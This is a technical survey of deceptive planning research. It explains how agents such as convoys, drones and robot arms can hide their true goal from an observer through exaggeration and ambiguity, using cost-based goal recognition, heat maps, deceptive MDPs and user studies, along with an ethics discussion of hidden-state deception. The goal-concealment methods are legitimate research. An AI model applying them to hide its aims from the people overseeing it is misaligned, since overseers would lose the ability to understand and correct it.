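# Deceptive Planning with a Known Model of the Environment: Methods and Limits

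## What is deceptive planning, and what is a model of the environment?

Deceptive planning is an area of artificial intelligence research about agents (robots, vehicles, software characters) that reach a goal while misleading observers about which goal it is. The agents deceive through their movements or other actions, and designers build in the deception on purpose. The field draws on path planning, which finds an efficient route from a start to a destination, and on goal recognition, which infers an agent's goal from its actions. A deceptive planner uses goal recognition to predict what an observer would conclude from each possible move, then picks moves that lead the observer to the wrong conclusion or to none.

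*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives a simple example. A convoy escorts a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer tracks the convoy and plans to send an assassin as soon as she knows which destination it is heading for. The convoy must arrive before she works this out. She knows the road map and the five possible destinations, and she sees where the convoy goes.

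A path can be more or less deceptive. Every path deceives at its first step if the observer starts out thinking all five destinations equally likely, and no path still deceives her once she sees the convoy stop. The planner can only affect the steps in between. Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive when the observer does not rate the real destination above all the others. They then ask how wrong her beliefs are at each step, how few truthful steps the path contains, and how close the convoy gets to its destination before the deception ends. They care most about closeness, because a convoy that circles a decoy all afternoon deceives for longer but still has the whole dangerous journey ahead of it.

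### States, actions and the transition model

Most of the later work describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in, such as the cells of a grid), a set of actions, and rewards or costs for what the agent does. Its transition model, also called the environment dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes a particular action in a particular state.

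For example, a delivery drone might fly over a grid in a crosswind. In one windy cell, the action "fly north" moves it one cell north with probability 0.8, and the wind pushes it one cell east or one cell west with probability 0.1 each. Those three probabilities are one row of the transition model and must add up to one. The full model has a row for every action in every state, so a grid of 49 by 49 cells with eight directions of travel needs 19,208 rows. The convoy's road map is an easier special case, in which every turn leads to exactly one place and every probability is 0 or 1.

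A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. A Q-function gives the expected future reward of taking a certain action in a certain state and then following a given policy. Suppose that reaching the northern cell is worth 100 to the drone, and that carrying on from either side cell is worth 60. Then the Q-value of "fly north" is 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 = 92. (Most papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below one, which this sum leaves out.) Each term contains a transition probability, so anyone without the table cannot do the sum and has to estimate the Q-value by flying the drone north many times and averaging the results.

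The agent's goal is represented by a reward function. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) give each candidate goal its own reward function. They assume that the observer knows all of these functions and tries to work out which goal the agent is pursuing.

In this literature, "model" can also refer to an observer model, the agent's formula for what the observer believes. It takes the part of the journey seen so far and returns a probability for each candidate goal. Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer, who does not suspect deception and expects an agent to take a reasonably efficient route to its goal. Lewis and Miller (2023) make the same assumption in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*. The transition model and the observer model are separate assumptions, and either can be wrong while the other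 is right. For example, the agent could have a perfect road map but be wrong about what the assassin's controller thinks.

### Exaggeration and ambiguity

The convoy could use exaggeration, driving straight at a decoy destination so that the observer expects it there, then turning off late. It could also use ambiguity, choosing roads that serve several of the five destinations about equally well, so that she has no good reason to favour any of them. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) builds both strategies into one planner, and *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) lists them as the two common types in the literature.

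Masters and Sardina point out that if exaggeration works, the assassin goes to the wrong place. If ambiguity works, the controller does not know where to send him, but she may still guess right, with a one in five chance if she picks blindly among five places.

Liu and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with an escort driver in Paris who has three possible destinations. The driver takes a road that isn't the best route to any of them but makes some progress towards all three. A later right turn probably rules out one destination and leaves the other two open. On an open grid with one real goal and one false one, the planner in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) incurs a penalty for any difference between its distances to the two goals. It therefore moves towards the line equally far from both, stays near it for a while and then turns to the real goal.

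Both ideas come from a general theory of deception by Bell and Whaley, two military strategists. They defined deception as "the distortion of perceived reality" and held that there are only two ways to achieve it, showing the false (simulation) and hiding the true (dissimulation), each with three variations. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) describes simulation as telling a lie and dissimulation as a lie of omission. Masters and Sardina applied these terms to path planning, and many papers still say "simulation" where others say "exaggeration". This sense of the word is unrelated to computer simulation, which the field also uses to run its agents.

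The two vocabularies do not match perfectly. Bell and Whaley's theory treats all deception as hiding something. Masters and Sardina's definitions keep that feature, so any step at which a decoy looks more likely than the real goal counts as both simulation and dissimulation. "Ambiguity" in the later papers is narrower than dissimulation, because it requires the candidate goals to stay close to equally likely, which they do not when a convoy is heading straight for a decoy.

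People use such tricks without any theory. In a pencil-and-paper study cited by Masters and Sardina, Jian and colleagues asked volunteers to draw a route while imagining they were under surveillance. The researchers counted 38 recognisable strategies in the drawings, including heading straight for a decoy. Researchers had also tried both approaches with robots before the path-planning work. Shim and Arkin built robotic "squirrels" that visited empty food caches when they judged that they were being watched, and these kept their food significantly longer than robots that did not deceive. Root and colleagues hid the route of a ground force by having reconnaissance drones fly over every road that could carry military traffic, so watching the drones gave the defender no information about the route. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) still starts from the two-part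 scheme, but criticises earlier studies for considering only a single encounter between agent and observer.

### Three kinds of access to an environment

How much a planner can learn about the effects of its actions varies widely between settings. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) ranks three cases by strength.

The strongest kind of model is a full transition model. For the drone in the windy cell, the planner looks up the transition probabilities, which are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. It can compute Q-values and a policy from the table before the drone takes off.

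The next kind of model is a simulator, which theorists also call a generative model. The planner chooses any state and action, and the simulator returns one next state, drawn with the true probabilities. A planner that repeatedly samples the result of flying north from the windy cell might get "north", "north" and then "east", without ever seeing the figure 0.8. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Kearns and Singh in 1999.

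Counting the answers gives an estimate of the missing row. The estimate of the 0.8 probability will typically be off by about 0.04 with 100 queries and by about 0.004 with 10,000. There are 19,207 other rows to estimate. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use the samples. A model-based method uses them to estimate the table, then plans with that estimate. A model-free method adjusts its Q-function or policy directly after each sample, without building a table. But in the deceptive planning literature, "model-based" usually means that the planner has the true table from the start.

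The weakest kind of access is live interaction alone. The agent begins at its starting point, acts, and sees where it ends up. To learn what happens in a distant cell, it has to travel there, possibly hundreds of times. With a simulator, it doesn't have to make the trip. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that simulators "decouple learning from the need for exploration".

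Stronger access can always replace weaker access. Someone with the table can simulate the environment by drawing random next states from its rows, and someone with a simulator can reproduce live interaction by beginning every run at the starting point. Recovering stronger access from weaker access requires samples and leaves some error.

A city map is close to a full transition model because it shows where every turn leads. It doesn't show how long the drive takes, so Savas and colleagues added real travel-time distributions to the streets in their Manhattan case study. A physics engine, which calculates how simulated bodies move, is a simulator. It produces the next state on request but provides no table of transitions. In practice, it often allows a little less access than the textbook definition. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) describes local access,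 in which the learner can return only to states it has already visited. Most simulators make this easy because they can save and reload a state, and it avoids the risk of starting from a situation that could never arise. Unfamiliar terrain offers only live interaction, at least until somebody surveys it.

Lewis and Miller observe that most successful methods for deceptive planning need the strongest kind of model. Replacing that model with a simulator is not a simple fix, since they found that a method that deceived well with a known model did poorly when it had to learn from samples.

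### Uses, and the ethics of hiding a goal

Researchers most often mention deceptive planning as a way to keep a destination private. Lewis and Miller describe a commander whose troops face an ambush if the enemy learns where they are going, and Savas and colleagues describe a delivery drone that might escape attack by hiding where it will land. Masters and Sardina note that researchers sometimes prefer the term "privacy protection" to "deception". Other uses include defending computer networks and misleading attackers in order to trap them. Researchers also suggest using it in games, on the grounds that characters who lie and cheat are more believable and more fun to play against. Liu and colleagues add crime writers, who must not give away the ending, and magicians.

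The experiments are more modest than these examples. Masters and Sardina tested their paths on maps from video games. Lewis and Miller evaluated only on path planning, which they list as a limitation. Savas and colleagues went somewhat further, using online user studies and the Manhattan data.

Lewis and Miller use a distinction from the philosopher John Danaher to judge whether such agents are acceptable. They write that deception about the outside world is problematic because it distorts the target's picture of a reality that exists independently of the deceiver. Whether deception about the agent's own internal state is wrong depends on the motive. Their agent hides only its reward function, for the sake of privacy, so it is permissible by this distinction, though they concede that malicious agents could use the same technique on vulnerable people.

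In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher (2020) discusses several ways a robot can deceive. He thinks that deception about the external world matters in practice but raises no special problem, because any rules that bind a human who deceives in this way should also bind a robot. He worries most about what he calls hidden state deception, in which a robot gives a misleading signal to conceal a capacity or internal state that it has. He regards this as a form of betrayal. In one of his examples, a robot turns its eyes away from a person but keeps recording through a concealed camera. An agent that conceals its goal fits the definition of hidden state deception fairly well.

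The disagreement is smaller for the convoy than for a household robot, because Danaher is mainly concerned with robots and the people who use them, and an observer planning a murder does not use the convoy. He also allows that some deception has a benign purpose, and he wants people to ask whose motives a robot's signals serve, which leaves room for Lewis and Miller's appeal to motive. His account gives much less support to the idea that deceiving others about one's own goal is the milder kind of deception. On that account, a delivery robot that hid its destination from its own customer would be hard to defend.

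## How does a planner hide its destination on a known map?

On a known map, a planner can predict an observer's guesses by comparing travel costs. If the convoy takes a road that brings it much closer to the airport and hardly any closer to the hospital, the airport is the better guess. Cost-based goal recognition turns this comparison into a formula. Masters and Sardina's planner uses the formula to find places where the observer's best guess would be wrong, and sends the convoy through them.

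### Guessing the goal from travel costs

Older goal recognition programs matched an agent's actions against a library of plans that someone had to write, and nobody can list every route through a city. Miquel Ramirez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds the lowest-cost way to reach a given goal. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina explain how the probabilistic version of this method works.

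For each candidate goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes everything the observer has seen the agent do, in the same order, and the lowest-cost plan that leaves out at least some of it. The cost difference for that goal is the cost of the first plan minus the cost of the second. If the convoy's route so far would be a long detour on the way to the hospital, the hospital has a high cost difference and is an unlikely destination.

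The observer then converts the cost differences into probabilities. A goal with cost difference X gets the score e^(−βX) / (1 + e^(−βX)), and each score is divided by the total so that they add up to one. The positive number β sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. When β is large, even a small detour counts heavily against a goal. When β is close to zero, all the goals look about equally likely.

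The method is slow because the planner has to solve two problems for every goal and start again whenever the agent moves. Masters and Sardina simplified it in two stages for agents that travel on a map. They first replaced the second cost with the lowest cost from the start to the goal, regardless of what the observer has seen. This usually doesn't change the result, because most maps have several equally short routes to a goal, and avoiding one of the observed places rarely makes the route longer.

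They proved that the two versions differ only when every cheapest route to a goal passes through all the observed places. Ramirez and Geffner had defended their original formula with such a case, in which an agent on a grid walks straight north, with one goal directly ahead and one on each side. The goal ahead is 10 steps from the start by the straight route and 12 by a route that avoids the observed cells, so its cost difference is −2. Each side goal is 15 steps from the start with or without the observed cells, so its cost difference is 0. The original formula therefore gives the goal ahead a slightly higher rating, while the simpler one gives all three goals the same rating.

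Ramirez and Geffner thought the goal ahead should have this advantage because it predicts the observed steps better. Masters and Sardina reply that the advantage disappears when a goal has more than one optimal route. In their counterexample, one goal has two optimal routes and another has 3,003, and the original formula can't distinguish them either. When they ran the disputed case, the probabilities were 0.342 for the goal ahead and 0.329 for each of the others. The case never came up in their randomly generated problems.

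The second stage removes the agent's past. The cheapest route to a goal through the observed places consists of the stretch already covered and the cheapest way to finish. The stretch already covered costs the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. This leaves:

cost difference for goal g at place n = (cheapest cost from n to g) − (cheapest cost from the start to g)

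A goal is more likely if its cost difference is lower. Suppose the airport was 30 minutes away when the convoy set out and is now 10 minutes away, so its cost difference is −20. If the hospital was 25 minutes away and is now 20 minutes away, its cost difference is −5, and the observer should consider the airport more likely. The formula measures how much closer the agent has come to each goal since it started.

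The formula does not depend on the route the agent took to reach n. For a given starting point, the planner can therefore calculate the observer's belief at every place on the map before the agent moves. Masters and Sardina call the result a heat map.

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) lists the conditions for this to work. The observer must know where the agent started and be able to tell everything relevant about its situation from its location. The agent must also have visited the observed places in the order the observer saw them. Ordinary travel meets all these conditions, but many other tasks don't.

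They also tested the formulas on 774 problems set in video-game landscapes and in layouts of connected rooms. In the rooms, Ramirez and Geffner's version often ran past a three-minute limit, while the version without the agent's past took about three seconds. The simplified version always ranked the same goal first or joint first, but its probabilities were often quite different because the simplification preserves only the ranking. The simplified cost differences are often large negative numbers, which bring every goal's score close to 1 and flatten the distribution. Adding 800 to every cost difference mostly fixed this. In the rooms, it reduced the average gap between the two versions' probabilities from 0.19–0.49 to about 0.05 or less.

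This method ignores the path an agent has taken, which is an odd thing to expect of a human observer. It assigns the same probabilities to someone who has zigzagged past every gate in an airport as to someone who walked straight to the same spot. Masters and Sardina acknowledge this weakness, which the original method shares. Their 2019 paper, *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, proposes a formula that gives less confident predictions when an agent behaves inefficiently, whether the agent is deceiving or just irrational.

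### A worked example

An agent moves on a 7 by 7 grid whose columns and rows are numbered from 0 to 6. Each step takes it one cell up, down, left or right and costs 1. It starts at (3,0), in the middle of the bottom row. Its real goal is the top left corner, (0,6), and the decoy is the top right corner, (6,6). Both are nine steps from the start. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the observer's belief in each goal is proportional to e raised to minus the cost difference for that goal.

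Suppose she sees the agent at (4,3). The real goal is now 7 steps away, so its cost difference is 7 − 9 = −2. The decoy is 5 steps away, so its cost difference is 5 − 9 = −4. The two weights are e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so she gives the real goal a probability of 7.4 / (7.4 + 54.6) ≈ 0.12 and the decoy a probability of about 0.88.

She would think the same anywhere else in column 4, because a step up brings the agent equally close to both goals. The whole heat map therefore comes down to one number for each column:

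| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the real goal | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

An agent that goes straight up the middle column keeps the observer's belief in the real goal at 0.50 until it reaches (3,6), three steps from that goal. Then it turns left, and her belief jumps to 0.88 at the next cell. The route takes nine steps, the fewest possible. The other 83 shortest routes leave the middle column earlier and reveal the goal sooner. If the agent goes left on its first move, the observer already favors the real goal at (2,0).

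So on this grid the agent can deceive without travelling any further than an honest agent. These figures depend on the map being correct, since a wall the planner didn't know about could change the distances and therefore the beliefs.

### How close can the agent get before it gives itself away?

In Masters and Sardina's sense, every step is either deceptive or truthful, and a tie between the real goal and a decoy counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point is the last place on a path where the real goal is not the observer's single most likely guess. It is (3,6) on the route up the middle column, and the starting cell on a route that starts by going left and never comes back.

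A path can include truthful steps before its last deceptive point, for example when it drifts towards the real goal and then turns back towards the decoy. Masters and Sardina call such a path weakly deceptive. A strongly deceptive path has no truthful steps before its last deceptive point.

The last deceptive point on a path should come late, and lateness is better measured by the steps remaining after that point than by the steps taken to reach it. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, the last deceptive point on one path comes at step 312, with 200 steps still to go. On another it comes at step 203, with 10 steps to go. The second path is better because its agent has far fewer steps left to take with its destination exposed.

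They instead use path completion, which is the lowest cost from the start to the goal minus the lowest cost from the agent's current position to the goal. It measures how much of the necessary journey the agent has completed, regardless of detours. On the grid, path completion is 9 − 3 = 6 at (3,6) but only 9 − 6 = 3 at the decoy, although the agent has to walk nine steps to reach the decoy.

Every map limits how high path completion can be at the last deceptive point. Each goal has a distance within which it is always the most likely guess, which Masters and Sardina call the radius of maximum probability. Every step inside this radius is truthful, so no path can have its last deceptive point there. The planner could find the radius by searching outwards from the real goal until it reaches a deceptive point, but there is a quicker method.

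Let a be the cheapest cost from the start to the real goal, b the cheapest cost from the start to the decoy, and c the cheapest cost between the two goals. Take any place n where the real goal is no likelier than the decoy, and let d be the cost from n to the real goal. Since a lower cost difference means a likelier goal, the real goal's cost difference must be at least as high as the decoy's:

d − a ≥ (cost from n to the decoy) − b

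A trip from the real goal to the decoy by way of n can't be cheaper than the direct trip, so the cost from n to the decoy is at least c − d. Substituting this gives d − a ≥ c − d − b, and therefore:

d ≥ (c + a − b) / 2

On the grid, the bound is (6 + 9 − 9) / 2 = 3. No path can keep the observer undecided closer than three steps from the goal, and the middle column reaches this limit. With several decoys, the planner calculates the bound for each and uses the smallest. The argument assumes distances are the same in both directions, so it would not hold with one-way streets.

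Masters and Sardina reach the same formula by finding the point on the lowest-cost route between the two goals where the two cost differences are equal. This gives the planner a place to aim for as well as a bound. For a convoy with five possible destinations, the planner can find the bound for the real one with only nine lowest-cost route calculations and no probabilities.

The formula also shows that a good decoy is close to the real goal and far from the start. If the real goal lies on the way to the decoy, then b = a + c and the bound is zero, so the agent can appear to be heading for the decoy until it stops. If the start lies directly between the two goals, then c = a + b and the bound is a, the full distance from the start to the real goal. For example, an agent leaving a corridor by one of its two exits reveals its goal with its first step towards that exit.

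When a map has several goals, some are easier to hide than others. In an example from Masters and Sardina, one goal is 8 steps from the start, another is 11, and the two are 9 steps apart. The radius is 3 for the nearer goal and 6 for the farther one.

The radius does not determine whether places outside it are deceptive. The bottom left corner of the 7-by-7 grid is six steps from the real goal, twice the radius, but the observer is 99.8 per cent sure of the real goal there. On most maps, the tipping point also falls between two locations. When a grid allows diagonal moves of length about 1.41, for example, the formula can give a bound of 3.53 when the nearest cells on the route between the goals are 3.41 and 4.82 from the real one. The planner then uses the nearest cell beyond the bound that is still deceptive, which Masters and Sardina call the target.

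### Four ways to build the path

Masters and Sardina tested four strategies for building a path, all of which pass through the target on their way to the real goal.

The first is exaggeration, in which the agent takes a shortest route to the decoy and then a shortest route from there to the real goal. On the 7-by-7 grid this takes 15 steps instead of 9. The formula still gives the decoy a higher probability for two steps after the agent has passed through it, and the observer's estimate doesn't return to 0.50 until the agent reaches (3,6). Masters and Sardina point out that a human wouldn't be fooled for that long. Once she has seen the convoy drive through the decoy without stopping, she knows it is going somewhere else.

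In the second strategy, the agent skips the decoy and takes a shortest route to the target. On the 7-by-7 grid, this route is the middle column, which happens to be perfectly deceptive. On other maps, the shortest route to the target can pass through places where the real goal is already the best guess, so the path may be only weakly deceptive.

The third strategy is meant to avoid such places by adjusting the search itself. The standard search algorithm, A*, repeatedly extends the route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Masters and Sardina multiply the estimate by a constant greater than one wherever the agent seems closer to the real goal than to the decoy. This makes routes on the decoy's side score better whenever there is a choice.

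In the fourth, the planner uses the heat map to delete every truthful place, then finds the shortest route to the target through what remains. On the 7-by-7 grid, it would delete columns 0 to 2. The resulting path has no truthful steps before the target, and no other fully deceptive path through the target is shorter.

They compared the four strategies with an ordinary shortest path on 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three candidate goals at random places in each problem. They cut off each path at the radius, since every path is truthful from there on, and used Ramirez and Geffner's method to check whether the observer was deceived at various points before it. The table gives the average cost of the complete path and the percentage of paths that were deceptive at each point.

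| Strategy | Path cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78 | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| To the decoy first | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Straight to the target | 245.2 | 92 | 76 | 62 | 74 |
| To the target, favouring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 90 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| To the target, truthful places deleted | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Going to the decoy first made the journey 74 per cent longer than the shortest path. Deleting truthful places deceived just as consistently but made the journey only 15 per cent longer. Its paths were barely longer than those of the two strategies with shorter paths, which left between a quarter and two fifths of paths exposed at the 90 and 99 per cent marks. The adjusted search was no more reliable overall than going straight to the target. Even the shortest path was usually deceptive near the start, because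 an agent that has hardly moved has revealed little about its destination.

Computing a path by deleting truthful places took almost 7,000 times as long as computing the shortest path. The planner worked out the beliefs at each place as it reached it. With a heat map computed in advance, each check would be a simple lookup, so an agent that often travels on the same map would have to do most of this computation only once.

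The two perfect scores are unsurprising because the planner and the test used essentially the same theory of what the observer believes, so a path with no truthful places was almost bound to pass. The experiment gives good evidence about cost and about how often the shortcuts fail, but not about human observers, since no people took part. Savas and colleagues, who later tested the method on people alongside their own, describe its version of exaggeration as a simple heuristic. That description fits the trip to the decoy, but the fourth strategy comes with a guarantee.

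Masters and Sardina also noticed that goal recognition design can make exaggeration easier. Researchers in this field change the layout of a place so that an observer can identify people's goals sooner, for example by separating routes that used to overlap. But when routes separate early, a deceptive agent can also commit to a decoy early.

### Deceptive movements for robots

A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles has a problem similar to the convoy's, but it doesn't move between places on a grid. An arm with seven joints and only 20 positions for each joint has 1.28 billion possible postures, far too many to search the way a planner searches a street map. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied how people would deceive in this situation and built a mathematical model that lets a robot do the same. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015),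 in *Deceptive robot motion*, report seven user studies, including one on what happens when the robot deceives repeatedly.

First, six members of the public and a professional animator each drew paths for a simple on-screen robot in 11 scenes with two or three possible goals. When asked for a normal movement, all the members of the public drew a straight line. When asked for a deceptive one, they exaggerated towards the wrong goal in 67 per cent of the main scenes, switched back and forth between goals in 14 per cent, moved to the wrong goal without exaggerating in 7 per cent, and kept the goal ambiguous in about 5 per cent.

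These figures are a rough guide because there were only six participants. Participants also changed strategy from scene to scene, and their comments suggest they did so to try something new rather than because the scene called for it. Some of their ideas have no counterpart on a grid. Several wanted the robot to dart to its goal at the end, before an observer could react. Others wanted it to move slowly, because people who are lost tend to slow down and wander.

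The model assumes an observer who expects the robot to move efficiently. For each goal, the model compares the cost of the movement so far plus the lowest cost of finishing with the lowest cost from the start. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, as in Masters and Sardina's simplification. This leaves e raised to minus the cost difference, the same rule used for the 7-by-7 grid. The main change is that cost is the square of the robot's speed added up over the movement, instead of the number of steps.

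The planner then looks for the movement that makes the observer's belief in the real goal, added up over time, as small as possible. Other sums produce the other strategies that people drew:

- For exaggeration, the planner makes the belief in one chosen decoy as large as possible. With only two goals, this is the same as making the belief in the real goal small.
- For switching, the planner follows a timetable that says which goal the robot should appear to be heading for at each moment.
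- For ambiguity, it minimises the gap between the beliefs in the two likeliest goals.

The planner finds such a movement by functional gradient descent. It starts with the straight line, represented as a fixed number of postures equally spaced in time. It calculates how a small change to each posture would affect the sum, changes the whole movement slightly in the direction that most improves the sum, and repeats. One term keeps each new version close to the last. The planner also spreads every local change over the rest of the movement to keep it smooth, and a constraint keeps the robot away from obstacles.

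This procedure finds only locally best movements, because it compares each movement only with slightly different ones. If the robot's first path passes to the left of a pillar, the planner stays on the left even when a path to the right would deceive much better, because every small change towards the right brings the robot closer to the pillar. A search that compares all routes on a grid would find the better side. The first path and the smoothness requirement can therefore determine which solution the planner returns.

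The drawings include some movements that this leaves out. Of the people who exaggerated, 71 per cent took the robot over the top of the decoy, often circling it first, but the planner's solution passes underneath. The animator preferred to line the robot up with the decoy, move towards it, and turn away just before arriving. Dragan and colleagues say that their model can't produce that strategy, and that the preference for smooth movements can rule out sudden changes of speed and direction that would help to deceive.

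The limitation had little effect in practice. In tests with new participants, all the deceptive movements were significantly more deceptive than an ordinary one, and the model's movements did almost as well as the animator's. Exaggeration was more deceptive than switching or ambiguity, as the model had predicted. The method also worked for robot arms.

This result seems to conflict with Masters and Sardina's, whose best path avoids the trip to the decoy, because the two groups measured different things. Dragan and colleagues add up how wrong the observer is throughout the movement and do not penalize its length, so a robot that makes her confidently wrong scores best. Masters and Sardina care most about how close the agent gets before she works out its destination. Exaggeration is no better than the middle column by that standard, and it takes six more steps on the 7-by-7 grid.

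The later studies looked at what people thought of a robot that had tricked them. Deception sometimes improved their opinion of the robot, but it could also damage their trust, especially if they thought the robot had done it on purpose. Some refused to believe that a robot could intend to deceive and explained its behaviour another way. When the robot tried to deceive the same people repeatedly, the strategy that worked best the first time stopped working.

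### Hiding the purpose of a task

A planner may also want to hide a goal that is not a place, such as what a robot in a kitchen or workshop is making. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) addresses this problem in classical planning, where a state is a list of facts that are true or false, such as "block A is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Liu and colleagues describe this work as extending an approach similar to Masters and Sardina's to more general problems, and note that both approaches need a model.

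Unlike Masters and Sardina's observer, who sees exactly where the agent is, Kulkarni and colleagues' observer doesn't see the agent's actions. She knows the starting state, the possible goals and the effects of every action. Each action produces an observation, but several actions can produce the same one, and she receives the full list of observations only when the agent has finished.

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. Sensors on the table and on the robot's gripper show an observer what kind of action the robot has taken, but not which blocks it has used. When the robot picks up A, the observer knows only that it is holding one of the three blocks. When it puts A on B, she knows only that one block is on top of another, which leaves six possible arrangements. If the candidate goals are "A on B", "B on C" and "C on A", she can't rule out any of them. If the gripper sensor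 also identified the block, she would know that A was on top, and only the real goal, "A on B", would fit.

Kulkarni and colleagues call a plan k-ambiguous if it achieves the real goal and the observer's final set of possible states is consistent with at least k of the candidate goals. The plan in the example is 3-ambiguous. The same method can instead make a robot's goal clear to its human teammates, by requiring the final set to be consistent with at most j goals. If a robot can build either a chair or a table from parts and is building the chair, it should then start with the seat or the back rather than the legs, which both have.

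To find a k-ambiguous plan, the program tracks the agent's real state and every state the observer considers possible. For each action the agent might take next, it works out the resulting observation. It then tries every legal action from each state in the observer's current set, and the results that would have produced the same observation form the new set. The search ends when the agent's real state satisfies the real goal and the observer's set contains states that satisfy enough of the decoy goals.

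The first pass of the search treats two situations as duplicates if the agent's real state is the same in both, even if the observer's beliefs differ. This is fast but can miss solutions, because the agent sometimes has to reach the same state by a route that confuses the observer more. If the first pass fails, later passes compare two possible states at a time, then three, and so on, which guarantees that the search eventually finds a plan if one exists.

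Finding such a plan can take a very long time. With 10 true-or-false facts, there are 1,024 possible states, and the number of sets of states the observer could consider possible has 309 digits. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Masters and Sardina's planner needs only one probability for each goal at each location, because their observer's beliefs depend only on where the agent is. In Kulkarni and colleagues' setting, the observer's beliefs depend on the whole sequence of observations, so the planner cannot prepare a simple heat map of the agent's states in advance.

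Ambiguity is also a weaker requirement in this framework than in path planning. A decoy counts if any legal sequence of actions could have produced the observations, however wasteful the sequence. An observer who expects efficient behaviour, like the one in Ramirez and Geffner's method, might dismiss a decoy that requires a wasteful sequence. A plan can therefore be 3-ambiguous and still leave that observer with one obvious guess.

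Kulkarni and colleagues tested their programs on standard problems from the International Planning Competition and had a Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, carry out both kinds of plan in a cooking task. As in Masters and Sardina's maps, every action in these problems has exactly one possible result.

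## How does it plan when actions have uncertain outcomes?

A gust can push a drone off a fixed route, so the planner has to produce a policy instead. It also has to work out what the observer would conclude from each place the wind might take the drone.

### Rewards that depend on the observer's beliefs

In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) extend the ordinary MDP, where the reward depends on the agent's state and action, by making the reward also depend on what the observer currently believes. They call this a belief-induced reward. For example, a bank might be worth 10 to a gang of robbers if the police suspect a different bank, and −10 if they suspect this one.

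The planner treats the observer's belief as part of the state. If the agent can be in 100 cells and the observer can suspect any of three goals, there are 300 combined states, such as "in cell 40 while she suspects the second goal". Each action moves the agent according to the transition model, and may also change which goal the observer suspects, according to a rule for how she learns. Given both the transition model and this rule, the problem is an ordinary MDP with more states, and standard methods find the best policy. That policy includes misleading moves when they tend to lead to states with higher rewards.

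Later work calls this a deceptive MDP. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* defines it as an ordinary MDP plus a set of candidate reward functions (the true one and at least one false one), the observer's beliefs about which is true, and a belief-induced reward. Miura and Zilberstein proposed the closely related observer-aware MDP in 2021. According to *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), they used it for agents whose behaviour should be easy to read or predict, so the same mathematics applies to both honest and deceptive agents.

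In Ornik and Topcu's main example, robbers move on a grid with three banks, and the police know that one of the three is the target. Every move succeeds, so the only randomness is in what the police believe. At each step, the police keep their current suspicion with probability 0.9. Otherwise they pick at random among the banks that the robbers' last move brought closer. Standing in a bank also counts as evidence for it, so robbers who stay in their target bank have a one in ten chance of being discovered at each step, and it takes ten steps on average for the police to discover them.

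Robbers who ignore the police go straight to the bank and stay there. Once the police eventually realise this, the robbers lose 10 on every step. With the best deceptive policy, they average about 3.9 per step over 2,000 steps. In one run, the robbers arrived after eight steps, stayed until the police realised, left and pretended to want another bank until the police believed it, came back, and then repeated the cycle. Forbidding them to enter one of the two false banks made almost no difference, since they could use the other as a decoy, but forbidding both greatly reduced their reward.

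The framework leaves open what a belief is and how the observer forms it. Ornik and Topcu assume only that the number of possible beliefs is limited and that the observer's next belief depends on her current belief, the agent's state and its latest action. The police in the example are easy to fool because they don't remember falling for the same trick before. The agent and the observer both know the transition model.

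The robbers can tolerate some uncertainty about the police. When they knew only that the chance of the police reconsidering was between 0.05 and 0.2, and planned for the worst case, they still earned about 3.5 per step. When they planned for exactly 0.1, small errors in that figure hardly mattered, but they could lose much more if the true chance was above 0.2.

### An observer who reasons in probabilities

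Savas and colleagues specify the observer in much more detail. She gives each goal a probability instead of suspecting one goal at a time. She then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of a goal when the agent's behaviour so far matches how she expects an agent with that goal to travel.

The observer's expectations depend on her prior belief in each goal, a cost function such as distance, and a positive number α that sets how inefficient she expects the agent to be. Her prior is usually equal for all goals if she meets the agent only once. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows the cost function and α.

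The observer expects an agent with a particular goal to reach it with the highest possible probability, while minimising its total cost minus α times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how random the choices are, and is zero if the agent always does the same thing in a given state and log 4 ≈ 1.39 if it picks evenly among four actions. The observer expects only the lowest-cost routes when α is close to zero, and expects the agent to wander when α is large.

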